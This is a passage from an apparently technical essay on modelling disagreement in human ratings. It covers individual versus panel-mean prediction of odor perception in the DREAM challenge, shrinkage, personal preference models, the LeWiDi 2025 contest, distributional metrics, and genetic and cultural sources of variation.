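| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 38% |

On this line, the average of 0.21 for descriptors corresponds to a test-retest correlation of about 0.26, which puts the limit near 0.51. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain why the models averaged only 0.21. Keller and colleagues also write that the individual predictions leave much room for improvement, which fits the corrected limit better than their claim of near-optimal performance does.

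They also found that people who used a narrow range of the scale for a descriptor were harder to predict on it. A narrow range lowers the correlation when the noise doesn't shrink along with the range. If both shrink equally, as when someone halves all their ratings, the correlation doesn't change. Suppose one person's stable ratings have a standard deviation of 20, another's have a standard deviation of 5, and both have noise with a standard deviation of 15. The stable share of the variance is 64% for the first person and 10% for the second, so the limits on the correlation are 0.80 and 0.32.

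This problem is worse for descriptors because many of their ratings are zero. Keller and Vosshall report that the median person in the full dataset applied "fish" to 21 of the 1,000 stimuli. At that rate, we'd expect a person to give a nonzero "fish" rating to one or two of the 69 hidden molecules, and the correlation would depend almost entirely on those ratings. The range of ratings made no such difference for intensity and pleasantness, probably because raters had to move those two sliders on every trial, so nobody's ratings were mostly zeros.

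A person's tendency to rate high or low is easy to predict, but it doesn't affect a correlation. Jesgarzewsky and colleagues included this tendency in a model built on data from 41 people, mostly young women, who smelled six odors repeatedly while sensors recorded their breathing, heart rate and facial muscles. The odor and the person's rating tendency mattered most, and the bodily signals improved the predictions further. Some of those signals worked differently from person to person. But the researchers tested the model on a random quarter of the trials, so its training data included the same people rating the same six odors. The study therefore didn't test whether such a model could predict a person's reaction to a new molecule.

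### Why the winning method put little weight on the person

Li and colleagues won the individual task with random forests. A random forest is an average of many decision trees, each of which sorts molecules into groups by a series of tests on their chemical features and predicts the average training label of the group. Each person's forests learned from the mixture of labels mentioned in the first section:

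$$\text{target} = \alpha \times \text{own rating} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{panel mean}$$

They chose the weight $\alpha$ by repeatedly training on four-fifths of the 407 available molecules and testing on the rest. A weight of 0.2 did best, which they call surprising. For the 19 descriptors, the worst weight they tried was 1, which means training only on the person's own ratings.

Statisticians call this kind of pull toward a group average shrinkage, and a short derivation shows why it helps. A forest predicts by averaging labels. If its trees group the molecules the same way whatever the labels, then training it on a mix of the panel mean and the person's ratings gives the same predictions as training a separate model on each and mixing their outputs in the same proportions.

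Now take a molecule that neither model has seen. The personal model can pick up the part of this person's taste that chemistry predicts, which the panel model lacks. Let $G$ be the variance of that part across molecules. The personal model also makes extra errors, because it learned from one noisy rating per molecule instead of an average of 49. Let $E$ be the variance of those errors, and assume they are unrelated to the person's taste. A mixture with weight $\alpha$ misses a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the taste and takes on a fraction $\alpha$ of the extra error. Leaving aside mistakes that both models make, its average squared error is

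$$(1-\alpha)^2 G + \alpha^2 E$$

which is smallest at

$$\alpha = \frac{G}{G+E}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 6 points for this person's predictable taste and 12 for the extra error. Then $G$ is 36, $E$ is 144 and the best weight on the person's ratings is 0.2. The squared error is 36 if we ignore the person and four times as large, 144, if we use only their ratings. With a weight of 0.2, it is 28.8, which is 20% lower than if we ignore them.

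Real forests depart from this derivation because the labels also determine which features the trees test. This is probably another reason to mix, because with 4,884 features and only 407 molecules, a feature can easily match the noise in one person's ratings by chance. Steadier labels make such matches less likely.

The best weight depends on how much data there is as well as on how much people differ, so the 0.2 doesn't mean that taste in smell is 20% personal. If each person rated enough extra molecules to cut $E$ from 144 to 36, the best weight in the example would rise to 0.5, even though nobody's taste had changed. A consistent rater also deserves a higher weight than an erratic one, but Li and colleagues used 0.2 for everyone.

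Shrinkage helps least with people whose tastes run against the average, who most need a model of their own. If the panel mean for an odor is 70 and one person reliably rates it 10, the training target is 58. The model learns that this person likes the smell a little less than others do, when in fact they dislike it. Shrinkage improves the average score because most people are closer to the mean. How much harm it does depends on how many people have tastes like this person's.

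### Weighting qualities differently and reversing them

Higashi's comparison of ten public datasets addresses this question. They cover about 20,000 people who judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes, and Higashi added the Keller-Vosshall pleasantness ratings as a further test. The model describes each item by eight numbers $f_i$, its positions on qualities that everyone's judgments share. For ratings, it predicts person $j$'s response as

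$$\hat{y}_{ij} = w_j \cdot f_i + c_j$$

where $w_j$ holds that person's weight on each quality and $c_j$ is a constant. A neural network called an encoder reads some of a person's judgments and condenses them into four numbers, which determine the weights. Once trained, it can do this for people it has never seen, and 10 to 20 judgments are often enough.

Higashi compared four versions, each of which allows everything the one before it does:

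- D0 gives everyone the same weights.
- D1 lets people weight a quality more or less strongly, but never in the opposite direction.
- D2 lets the weights take any value, so a person can prefer the end of a quality that most people dislike.
- D3 adds a separate adjustment for each person and item, for reactions that no shared quality explains.

Suppose paintings differ only in how figurative they are, and the average person gives a figurative one 60 and an abstract one 40. Someone who puts twice the weight on this quality gives them 70 and 30, and someone who barely cares gives them 52 and 48. All three prefer the figurative painting, so the average correctly predicts which one they would choose. Someone with the opposite weight gives them 40 and 60, so a recommendation based on the average would give that person the painting they like less. When several qualities are involved, differences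 in weight alone can also change the choice. For example, two people who both like warmth and competence in a face may disagree about whether a warm face or a competent one is more appealing.

The table lists the main gains in correlation for people who were not in the training data. The fourth column compares D1 with D0, and the last compares D2 with D1.

| What people judged | Raters | Judgments used per person | Gain from reweighting | Further gain from allowing reversal |
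| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attractiveness of faces | 2,501 | 20 | +0.033 | +0.001 |
| Artworks | 553 | 20 | +0.092 | +0.011 |
| Artworks | 551 | 100 | +0.123 | +0.021 |
| Photographs, first dataset | 175 | 100 | +0.017 | +0.020 |
| Photographs, second dataset | 55 | 100 | +0.029 | +0.003 |
| Jokes | 10,849 | 20 | +0.039 | +0.004 |
| Pleasantness of odors | 55 | 100 | −0.002 | not given |

D1 beat D0 in eight of the ten datasets. In one of the exceptions, 60 people rated 5,500 faces and agreed so closely that there was little personal taste to model. Item-by-item adjustments did not help with new faces in any dataset where Higashi tried them, as we'd expect, since a reaction peculiar to one item doesn't carry over to others.

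The gain for faces is small, at 0.03, but the correlations cover all items, including many where the average already gives the right answer. Higashi also looked at pairs of items with nearly equal average ratings, where the average predicts no better than chance. D1 picked the item that the person preferred in 57% of these pairs for faces and 62% for artworks. In a task about which faces look alike, a model that had about 130 of a person's own judgments predicted their other answers correctly 64.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the majority vote of about 23 other people.

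In another face dataset, people arranged faces on a screen by how similar their personalities seemed. A model's predictions correlated more strongly with a person's held-out arrangements (0.338) than two halves of that person's arrangements correlated with each other (0.309).

On this dataset, Higashi also tried a shrinkage method much like Li's, blending a person's own arrangements with the population average. It scored highest of all, 0.351, when the test pairs included ones the person had already arranged. For new pairs, it did no better than the population average. To predict a person's taste in new items, a model has to learn which qualities that taste depends on.

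### Who reverses a shared preference

A small gap between D1 and D2 doesn't prove that nobody reverses, because D1 can learn two copies of the same quality with opposite signs. So Higashi also estimated each person's weights directly from their ratings. For attractiveness, only 1.6% of people had weights that overall pointed against the population's, and in the dataset with 60 raters nobody did. For artworks the figure was 9.6%, and 28% of people were on the opposite side from the population on the main direction of difference, which ran from abstract to figurative.

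These 28% are the part of a single-peaked distribution of preferences that falls past zero, and the distribution's center is close to indifference. It is hard to sort people into types and train one model for each, since there is no natural boundary between types.

The size of the tail also depends on who is rating. When 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, rated some of the same artworks, the gain from reweighting with 100 ratings was only +0.028. Cutting the original sample to 129 people still left a gain of +0.093 or more, so the number of raters doesn't explain the difference. Whether personal models seem necessary for art could therefore depend on which panel is tested.

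Demographic information was a poor substitute for a person's own judgments. For faces, the four numbers were good at predicting how strongly someone preferred male to female faces, but little better than chance at identifying the person's combination of sex and sexual orientation. For art, they reflected a person's taste for abstract work but not their age, gender or interest in art. A developer who wants to personalize predictions would therefore do better to ask people for 20 judgments than for demographic information.

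### Why personal modeling did not help with odor

Smell is the only domain in the comparison where people seem to differ greatly but the personal model did not help. For molecules that other people had rated, the change was −0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to +0.003. That interval is narrow enough to rule out a gain like the one for faces, at least with this model and these data. For new molecules the change was +0.006, which is compatible with zero. Treating the two concentrations of a molecule as separate items made no difference.

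One explanation is that people's tastes in smell have little structure for a model to learn. If people differed along a few broad qualities, such as a liking for sweet or musky smells, one person's ratings should help predict those of others with similar tastes. Higashi tested this by predicting how a person's ratings departed from the average, using the departures of the other 49 people in the training group. Even with 200 ratings from the person, the gain was only 0.010. The method uses no chemical features, so weak features can't explain the result.

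The other explanation is that the data are too limited. A method that relies on similar people needs a large pool of raters, and Higashi warns that it is insensitive with only a few dozen. On the second photograph dataset, the method again gained 0.01 or less, but the main model, which also had good image features, gained 0.029 with only 55 people in the test. Good features can therefore make up for a small panel. The odor model lacked such features. Its 181 chemical descriptors predicted the pleasantness of new molecules at only 0.27, well below the DREAM results of 0.71 for the panel mean and 0.41 for individuals.

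Neither explanation is fully convincing. A divide as strong as the one between people who prefer abstract art and people who prefer figurative art would probably have shown up even with 55 people, because they all rated hundreds of the same molecules. So preferences in smell probably don't split along a single dominant axis, at least among these New Yorkers. The data are much weaker evidence on whether people differ in many small ways. If each of several hundred receptors affects a person's reaction to a few molecules, then eight qualities and four numbers per person are too few to describe the resulting differences. Higashi did not use odor data to train the version with item-by-item adjustments.

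Some evidence points to such narrower structure. Keller and Vosshall found pairs of stimuli whose intensity ratings rose and fell together across people, and these correlations were unlikely to be chance even allowing for the roughly 300,000 possible pairs. People who rate everything as strong would produce some of this, so it isn't proof of shared receptors. Li's result also suggests that chemistry predicts some personal differences, since a weight of 0.2 on the person did better than the other weights Li's team tried. But the team's models covered 21 attributes and learned from about 400 molecules per person, while Higashi's covered only pleasantness and used 100 or 200 ratings. A personal model may be worth building for someone who has rated hundreds of molecules, but for someone who has rated twenty, no published model so far beats the panel mean at predicting how much they will like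 a new smell.

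## The case for predicting the spread of ratings

A personal model needs ratings from the person whose judgments it predicts, and most people will never rate even 20 molecules for such a model, let alone hundreds. A model that predicts the spread of a group's ratings needs no ratings from its future users. Its training data must include several ratings per item but need not identify the raters, so the owner of a dataset can publish just the tally of ratings for each item.

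The spread also helps people judge how far to trust an average. Suppose two molecules both have a mean pleasantness of 60, where 50 is neutral, and their ratings roughly follow a bell curve. About 16% of people dislike the smell if the standard deviation is 10, and about 34% do if it is 25. A soap maker choosing between the molecules would want to know this.

A third argument is that predicting the spread preserves minority judgments. If nine raters find a comment harmless and one finds it offensive, a majority vote records only "harmless", while a soft label also records 10% for "offensive". *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that many language researchers now want datasets to preserve such differences instead of reconciling them. Distributional reward models apply the same idea to chatbot answers.

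But tallies, like the pooled scores in Dravnieks's atlas, don't show whether the same people are in the minority each time. If 20% of raters object to each of ten jokes, one group may object to all ten, or the objectors may differ from joke to joke.

### How DREAM scored the spread

In the first DREAM contest's population task, teams predicted the standard deviation of the 49 ratings as well as the mean. According to *DREAMTools*, which describes a software package for scoring past DREAM contests, the organizers computed six correlations across the 69 test molecules, for the mean and the standard deviation of intensity, pleasantness and the descriptors. They then converted each correlation to a z-score, which measures how far the correlation exceeds what random predictions would get, and averaged the six z-scores.

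Cokelaer, who wrote the package's code for this contest, lists how much each correlation varies by chance. The figure is about 0.12 for intensity and pleasantness but only 0.03 for the descriptors, because averaging over 19 words cancels most of the random variation. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore worth about 4 points for pleasantness and about 18 for the descriptors, so the descriptors dominate the score.

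The team IKW Allstars had the best of the 19 entries, with a score of 8.87. Li's team, which won the individual task, came second. In their main text, Keller and colleagues list correlations for the means (0.78, 0.71 and 0.55) but not for the standard deviations, which we can estimate roughly. Six times 8.87 is about 53 points, and if those three correlations belong to the winning entry, they account for about 33. The other 20 points are equivalent to a correlation of about 0.39 on each of the three standard deviations. If the winner predicted the means less accurately than this, it must have predicted the standard deviations more accurately.

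The winning team also published its code, which gives separate results. In one version, the team trained random forests on 338 molecules and tested them on the 69 leaderboard molecules:

| Attribute | Correlation for the mean | Correlation for the standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensity | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Pleasantness | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 19 descriptors | 0.52 | 0.48 |

In the team's estimates from the training molecules, the mean was also easier to predict than the spread, at 0.66 against 0.28 for pleasantness and 0.49 against 0.39 for the descriptors. Those figures are probably a little high, since a tree that wasn't trained on a molecule at one concentration may have been trained on it at the other. The spread was hardest to predict for pleasantness in both tests, and its score of 0.24 is only about two standard errors above zero. This is disappointing, because people who choose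 smells for others would especially like to know which ones divide opinion.

Missing ratings make the spread harder to measure. Li and colleagues explain that when a person smelled nothing, the intensity was recorded as 0 and the other ratings were left blank. The winning team filled these blanks with a median when it fitted the means, but left them out when it fitted the standard deviations. Filling them in would have made the panel look more united than it was. Leaving them out can also hide disagreement. If half the panel can't smell a molecule and the other half agree that it smells of fish, the standard deviation for "fish" is small, even though the panel disagrees about whether the molecule smells at all.

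### How much the mean reveals about the spread

The descriptors' standard deviations were almost as easy to predict as their means. This is probably because the rating scale has ends. For any rating $y$ between 0 and 100, $y^2$ is at most $100y$. If the mean is $m$, the average of the squared ratings is therefore at most $100m$, and subtracting $m^2$ gives a limit on the variance:

$$\text{Var}(y) \le 100m - m^2 = m(100-m)$$

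The standard deviation can't exceed 50 when the mean is 50, 30 when it is 10, or 14 when it is 2. It reaches the limit only if every rating is 0 or 100.

Most descriptor means are low because most people leave the slider at zero. Suppose a share $p$ of raters apply a descriptor, and their ratings average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. The panel mean is then $50p$ and the variance is $20^2p + 50^2p(1-p)$.

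| Share of raters who apply the word | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1 | 8 |
| 10% | 5 | 16 |
| 30% | 15 | 25 |
| 50% | 25 | 29 |

In this example the mean determines the standard deviation, so a model could get every standard deviation right with no information about disagreement beyond what the mean implies.

The winning team used this relationship. For each attribute, its code fits the standard deviation $s$ as a function of the mean:

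$$s(m) = 100\,k_0\left[\left(\frac{m}{100}\right)^{k_1/2} - \left(\frac{m}{100}\right)^{2k_1}\right]$$

The curve is zero at both ends of the scale and rises to a hump in between, with $k_0$ and $k_1$ controlling its height and shape. One of the team's notebooks, *bad feature validation*, passes these fitted curves to the final model along with a weight for each attribute. This was a sensible way to compete because the scoring formula doesn't adjust for the mean, so a team that predicted the mean well could earn credit for it twice.

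We need a baseline that uses only the mean to test whether a model predicts disagreement itself. The simplest baseline reads the standard deviation off the curve at the model's own predicted mean. A stricter test subtracts the curve's value at the actual mean from each molecule's actual standard deviation, then checks whether the model can predict the remainder. Suppose two molecules both have a mean of 20 for "warm", where the curve gives 27, but their standard deviations are 12 and 38. The remainders are −15 and +11, and a model that uses only the mean can't predict which molecule has which. DREAM's score included no such test, so a good score on the standard deviation doesn't show that a model could pass one.

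The low result for pleasantness fits this explanation. For means between 30 and 70, the largest possible standard deviation only varies from 46 to 50, so knowing the mean helps little in predicting the spread.

The ends of the scale can also mislead people who compare attributes. Li and colleagues measured disagreement by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and found it much larger for the 19 descriptors than for intensity and pleasantness. But this ratio is large whenever a word is rare. In the table above, it is about 7.5 for the word that 2% of raters apply, on which they nearly all agree, and 1.1 for the word that 50% apply, on which they are evenly split.

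### Predicting the whole distribution

A standard deviation also leaves out the shape of the disagreement, as the "garlic" example in the first section showed. Suppose two panels of eight people rate the pleasantness of different smells:

- First panel: 30, 30, 30, 30, 70, 70, 70, 70
- Second panel: 10, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 90

Both panels have a mean rating of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The first panel is split into two camps with nobody in the middle, while six of the eight people in the second agree exactly. A company might sell two products to the first panel, but that would make little sense for the second.

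Soft labels preserve this difference, but researchers need a way to score a predicted distribution against the actual one. Cross-entropy is the log loss from the first section, averaged over the raters' answers. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share moved times the distance it moves. Each of the first panel's eight ratings must move 20 points to match the second panel's, so the Wasserstein distance is 20.

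Leonardelli and colleagues give an example from a dataset about sarcasm. Someone walks into a room, Steve says "hi!", and the reply is "hi". Four raters scored the reply's sarcasm as 1, 1, 2 and 3, on a scale from 1 to 6. The two models in this table are invented:

| Sarcasm score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual raters | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
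| Model A | 50% | 25% | 5% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 50% | 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Using natural logarithms, both models have the same cross-entropy:

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.25\ln 0.25 + 0.25\ln 0.05) \approx 1.44$$

Their Manhattan distance is also the same, 0.4. But Model B makes the worse mistake, because it predicts that a fifth of raters will find a plain greeting completely sarcastic. Wasserstein distance accounts for how far the misplaced 20% has to move, which is one step for Model A and three for Model B, giving distances of 0.2 and 0.6.

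Cross-entropy scores are also hard to interpret, because a perfect prediction would score 1.04 on this item but 0 on an item where all raters agreed. The score is infinite if a model assigns zero probability to an answer that even one rater chooses.

For yes-or-no questions, a model that predicts the mean already predicts the distribution. If we count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the mean is the share of raters who say yes, and the rest say no. Replacing that share with the majority's answer loses information. The choice between predicting the mean and predicting the distribution only matters when there are three or more possible answers.

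### The 2025 contest on disagreement in language

LeWiDi, short for Learning With Disagreements, is a series of contests in which teams predict how people disagree about language. Like DREAM, its 2025 edition had two tasks on the same data. One was to predict the distribution of answers for each item, and the other was to predict each rater's answer. Fifteen teams entered. The organizers had scored earlier editions with cross-entropy, but in 2025 they used Manhattan distance for two datasets and Wasserstein distance for the two with numerical scales.

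The table gives the lowest error on each task, with the baseline's error in brackets. The baseline always predicts the most common distribution or answer in the training data.

| What people judged | Items | Raters in total | Distribution error | Individual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarcasm of a reply, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 0.746 (1.170) | 0.156 (0.239) |
| Whether a reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | 0.422 (0.518) | 0.289 (0.316) |
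| Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 0.983 (3.231) | 0.080 (0.362) |
| Whether one text implies another, contradicts it or neither | 500 | 4 | 0.233 (0.595) | 0.124 (0.345) |

The best entries reduced the baseline's distribution error by 70% and 61% on the two datasets where the same four people judged every item. They reduced it by 36% for sarcasm and 19% for irony, where hundreds of people each judged a small part of the data. The four raters had written explanations of their answers, and the best entries used them. An explanation can reveal the answer it justifies, so the large gains probably wouldn't carry over to data without explanations.

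The overall winner, Opt-ICL, trained a language model on more than 40 datasets in which people disagreed, then trained it further on each contest dataset. To predict a person's answer, it filled the prompt with as many of that person's earlier answers as would fit. The second-placed team, DeMeVa, also prompted a language model, using ten examples per rater. The third, twinhter, trained a smaller model on pairs of a text and a rater, and did best on the two datasets with four raters.

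All three teams predicted each rater's answer first and then counted the predictions to get a distribution. Leonardelli and colleagues see this as a sign that understanding individual raters improves predictions overall. This seems to weaken the claim that a distribution can be predicted without knowing who the raters are.

However, the way the contest defined a distribution partly explains this result. The target for each item was the tally from the few people who had rated it, and these teams knew who those people were. Suppose 30% of the public would call a reply ironic, but three of its five raters call nearly everything ironic. A model that has learned these raters' habits will predict 60% or more and score well, while one that correctly predicts the public's 30% will score badly. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in training, so the contest didn't test whether this approach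 works for new people.

Some teams did well without modeling raters. PromotionGo's system had no explicit rater features, but its error of 0.428 on irony tied for first place with Opt-ICL's 0.422. It created extra training texts by swapping words, rephrasing, and translating into other languages and back, then averaged several models. Uncertain Mis(Takes) tied for first place on the implication task by estimating how ambiguous each item was. It had a language model write 128 explanations per item, grouped the ones that implied each other, and measured how widely the groups varied.

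### When there are many possible answers

Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, compared the targets on a harder task. Crowdworkers read two sentences and chose a word that fit between them, such as "because" or "whereas". In one item, a man lowers a window and heavy rain is falling. One worker thought the man was ignoring the rain, while another thought the two events were happening at the same time. The data cover about 6,300 items with ten answers each, from 164 workers.

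The researchers trained separate versions of the same language model on the majority answer, on the distribution of answers, and on each worker's answers. They did this with the answers sorted into 5 broad categories and again with 17 narrower ones. For distributions, lower distances are better.

| Training target | Manhattan distance, 5 categories | Manhattan distance, 17 categories | Accuracy for individuals, 5 categories | Accuracy for individuals, 17 categories |
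| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority answer | 0.570 | 1.126 | 44% | 28% |
| Distribution | 0.547 | 0.878 | 46% | 29% |
| Each worker's answer | 0.367 | 1.187 | 84% | 44% |

Yung and colleagues conclude that each kind of model was best at the task it was trained for. This holds with 17 categories, where the distribution model did better on all four of their distance measures. With 5 categories, the individual-rater model predicted the distributions better on two of the four measures, including the one in the table, and was only slightly behind on the other two.

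The individual-rater model made its distributions by averaging its predictions for the ten people who had labeled each item. It therefore had the same advantage as the leading LeWiDi teams. It still lost with 17 categories, which is good evidence for predicting the distribution directly when there are many possible answers.

Yung and colleagues attribute the model's difficulties partly to inconsistent workers. Two of them often chose "no relation" when a passage was hard to interpret, and the model couldn't predict when they would. A distribution model has an easier task here because it only has to predict how often workers choose that label, not which worker will.

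The individual-rater model was also least accurate for people with unusual judgments. With 17 categories, its accuracy was 25% for the workers who agreed least with the majority and 44% for those who agreed most. Li's shrinkage method for odor has a similar weakness.

One weakness of soft labels is that they preserve mistakes along with minority views, and a model trained to predict the distribution learns to reproduce both. Yung and colleagues examined 300 answers, from three workers on 100 items, to find the cause of each disagreement. They attributed 31% of the answers to real ambiguity in the text and judged 11% to be plain errors.

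### The problem of small panels

The most serious objection to predicting the spread of ratings is that a distribution from a handful of raters is mostly sampling error. The irony dataset, for example, has about five raters per item. If half the public would call a reply ironic, the share among five random people has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and one panel in 16 will be unanimous.

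This limits how well any model can score. If the true share were 50%, a model that predicted it exactly would still have an average Manhattan distance of 0.375 from the tallies of such panels. If the true share were 20%, the average would be 0.26. The winning score on irony was 0.422, so much of the remaining error may come from the small panels. A model can reduce this part of the error by using information about who was on each panel, but that doesn't make it any better at predicting the public's judgments.

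Supporters can reply that a model doesn't need an accurate tally for any single item, because it learns from thousands of items and the errors in their tallies partly cancel out. This works with cross-entropy, which is lowest on average when the model predicts the true share (see the first section).

Manhattan distance can favor the wrong prediction when each item has only a few raters. Suppose 10% of the public find a remark offensive. In 59% of random panels of five, nobody will find it offensive. A model that predicts 0% will have an average Manhattan distance of 0.20 from the panels' tallies, while one that predicts the correct 10% will have 0.24. The metric therefore gives the better score to the model that predicts nobody is offended, which is the opposite of what supporters of soft labels want. Wasserstein distance has the same flaw because it also adds up absolute differences. PromotionGo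 trained its model on absolute error to match the contest's metric. Cross-entropy is awkward to use, but it is the safer choice with so few raters.

Another reply is to test models on larger panels. With 49 raters, as in DREAM, the standard error of a 50% share falls to 7 points. A standard deviation estimated from 49 people still has a standard error of about a tenth of its value, or 2.5 points for a standard deviation of 25. If the true standard deviations for pleasantness vary across molecules by about 3 points, a perfect model would correlate with the measured values at about 0.77. Sampling error of this size can't explain a result as low as 0.24, so either the models were missing something or the amount of disagreement varies very little from smell to smell. A larger panel would measure the spread more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much of the spread would remain if the same people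 rated the same smells again.

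## How much of the disagreement is stable

Suppose half of a panel rates the pleasantness of a smell at 30 and the other half at 70, and a week later the ratings again divide evenly between 30 and 70. We can't tell from these totals whether each person repeated their own rating or people switched at random. If they switched at random, the disagreement is noise, and no model could do better than predicting the panel mean of 50 for everyone. If everyone repeated their rating, the mean is 20 points off for every person both times, and it hides two groups with opposite tastes.

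Real disagreement usually contains both noise and lasting differences. The molecules that Keller and Vosshall repeated let us estimate the proportions.

### The split for odor pleasantness

Higashi removed each molecule's average and each rater's average from the pleasantness ratings. The residuals accounted for 68% of the variance. For the 20 molecules that people smelled twice, a person's first and second residuals correlated at 0.31.

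In the first section's formula, a residual is the personal reaction $p$ plus the noise $e$. If the noise on one occasion has nothing to do with the noise on the other, the two residuals share only $p$, so

$$\text{corr} = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\text{Var}(p)+\text{Var}(e)} = 0.31$$

Stable personal reactions therefore account for 0.31 × 68%, or about 21%, of all the variance in the ratings. The remaining 47 points of the 68% are momentary noise.

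The remaining 32% consists of molecule averages and rater offsets. We can roughly separate the two because other people's average rating of a molecule correlates with one person's ratings at about 0.51. Squaring this gives 26%, the molecule averages' share of the variance within one person's ratings, which the offset doesn't affect. That is about 24% of the total variance, which leaves 8% for the offsets.

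| Part of a pleasantness rating | Share of all variance |
| --- | --- |
| Molecule's average | 24% |
| Rater's offset | 8% |
| Stable personal reaction | 21% |
| Momentary noise | 47% |

These results partly support both averaging ratings and modeling individual raters. Noise accounts for more than twice as much of the variance in ratings as stable personal reactions do, so most of what averaging removes is noise. But personal reactions account for almost as much variance as differences between the molecules' average ratings. A model that predicted every molecule's average perfectly would correlate with one person's ratings at about 0.51, while a perfect model of that person would reach about 0.70. The best DREAM entry reached 0.41.

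The estimate assumes that the 20 repeated molecules are typical of the rest. The stable share would be 14% if the retest correlation over all the molecules were 0.2, and 27% if it were 0.4. The estimate also counts any real change in taste between the two occasions as noise, and anything temporary that affected both occasions, such as a cold, as stable. Keller and Vosshall had dropped the six people who did worst on their checks, so ratings from the general public would probably contain more noise.

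The 21% isn't all taste, either, because it includes lasting habits in how people use the scale.

People's tastes can also be very stable even when their single ratings have a low retest correlation. In one of Higashi's face datasets, seven people rated all 5,500 faces twice, and their residuals correlated at only 0.12 between the two rounds. Yet the pattern of which raters had similar tastes was almost identical in two halves of the data (split-half reliability 0.975). For paintings, people's preference for abstract over figurative work correlated at 0.96 between two halves of the artworks. Suppose someone likes abstract paintings 5 points more than other people do, and each rating carries 20 points of noise. One rating is almost no evidence of this preference, but the average of 400 ratings has a standard error of one point.

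Higashi's personal model showed no such broad preferences in the smell data. The stable 21% for smell may therefore consist mostly of raters' habits in using the scale and of reactions to a few molecules at a time, which are much harder to detect in noisy ratings.

### Scale use and ambiguous words

Li and colleagues compared the intensity ratings of three people in the DREAM data. For molecules they could smell, rater 10 used the whole scale fairly evenly, rater 29 favored 100, and rater 46 stayed around 50. These patterns span hundreds of molecules, so they are habits rather than noise. A model could learn them from a modest sample of a person's ratings, regardless of which molecules the person rated.

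It is less clear whether the model should learn these differences. If raters 29 and 46 have the same experience and only move the slider differently, a developer can remove the difference by converting each person's ratings to ranks. That would be a mistake if rater 29 smells everything more strongly, and we can't tell from the slider ratings whether that is the case.

The same ratings also contain noise. A molecule should smell stronger at a higher concentration, but people often rated the more concentrated sample as weaker. We can detect this noise without having anyone smell the same sample twice, because we know which sample should be rated stronger.

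Ambiguous words are another source of lasting disagreement. Li's team thinks the panel's even split over "warm" for 2-acetylpyridine may reflect the word's ambiguity. Ambiguity can't fully explain such splits, though, because the panel also divided sharply over "garlic", a much more specific word.

A person who understands "warm" in an unusual way will probably use the word the same way next week. On a retest, their ratings would look like a stable personal reaction, even if they smell exactly what everyone else does. To predict those ratings, a model would need data on how the person uses the word for familiar smells. A definition or a reference sample might remove this disagreement entirely, but no definition could remove disagreement caused by different receptors.

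### Receptor genes

Androstenone, a steroid derived from testosterone, smells sweaty or urinous to some people and sweet or floral to others, and some can't smell it at all. Keller, Zhuang and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic variation in a human odorant receptor alters perception*, traced part of this disagreement to a single gene. Of the 337 human odor receptors they tested in cultured cells, only OR7D4 responded strongly to androstenone. A common variant of its gene produces a receptor that barely works.

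The researchers then read this gene in 412 people in New York, who rated 66 odors in two sessions at least four days apart. Of these, 255 had two copies of the common working version, 100 had one working copy and one faulty copy, and 10 had two faulty copies. People with one faulty copy rated androstenone as weaker and more pleasant than people with two working copies did. They were also less likely to call it "sickening" and more likely to say it smelled of vanilla. The two groups' intensity ratings differed significantly for only two of the 66 odors, androstenone and its close chemical relative androstadienone.

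This is strong evidence that some disagreement is real, because the researchers found its cause in the raters' DNA and in cells in a dish, rather than inferring it from the ratings alone. But the gene doesn't fully determine whether a person can smell androstenone, since some people with two faulty copies could and some with two working copies couldn't. The two groups also differed a little in how pleasant they found vanillin and octyl acetate, which is harder to explain with this receptor.

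Li, Kamarck and colleagues (2022), in *From musk to body odor*, searched the genomes of 1,000 Han Chinese participants for variants associated with their ratings of ten odors. One variant explained about 13% of the variance in how intense people found Galaxolide, a synthetic musk, and another explained 4% for a main component of underarm odor. Both associations replicated in a smaller, more diverse group in New York. The team estimated that all genetic differences together account for 33% of the variance for the musk and 25% for the underarm component.

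Experience, rating habits and noise could account for much of the rest. For each odor, 100 of the Chinese participants gave two ratings, with a test-retest correlation of 0.75. Both ratings came from the same session, so a blocked nose would have affected both.

The genetic effects were also stronger for intensity than for liking. Every variant associated with pleasantness was also associated with intensity, and when the two groups were combined, no variant was significantly associated with the pleasantness of Galaxolide. People may like a musk more or less mainly because it smells stronger or weaker to them.

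*Genetic variation across the human olfactory receptor repertoire alters odor perception* extends the evidence beyond OR7D4. Across 332 people and 68 odors, it finds that variation in a single receptor is often associated with how people perceive an odor. Laboratory tests of the receptors confirmed ten such cases.

A model could predict these differences from a person's genes, or from their ratings of a few well-chosen smells. Someone who finds androstadienone faint will probably find androstenone faint too, since both activate the same receptor. But that rating would be little help in predicting how they perceive the other 64 odors.

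### Culture and personal taste

If disagreement came mainly from culture, a model could predict much of it from where a person lives. Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022), in *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, tested this with 225 people from nine non-Western communities, which ranged from hunter-gatherers to city dwellers. Each person smelled ten odors and lined them up from most to least pleasant. The choice of odor explained 41% of the variance in the rankings, culture explained 6%, and differences between individuals accounted for 54%. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

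The 6% for culture is, if anything, too high, because culture still explained 2% when the researchers randomly shuffled people between cultures. People from the same culture agreed only slightly more than people from different cultures, with average rank correlations of 0.32 and 0.28. The Maniq, a hunter-gatherer group, agreed least with the other communities, but they also agreed least among themselves, so they had no shared taste of their own.

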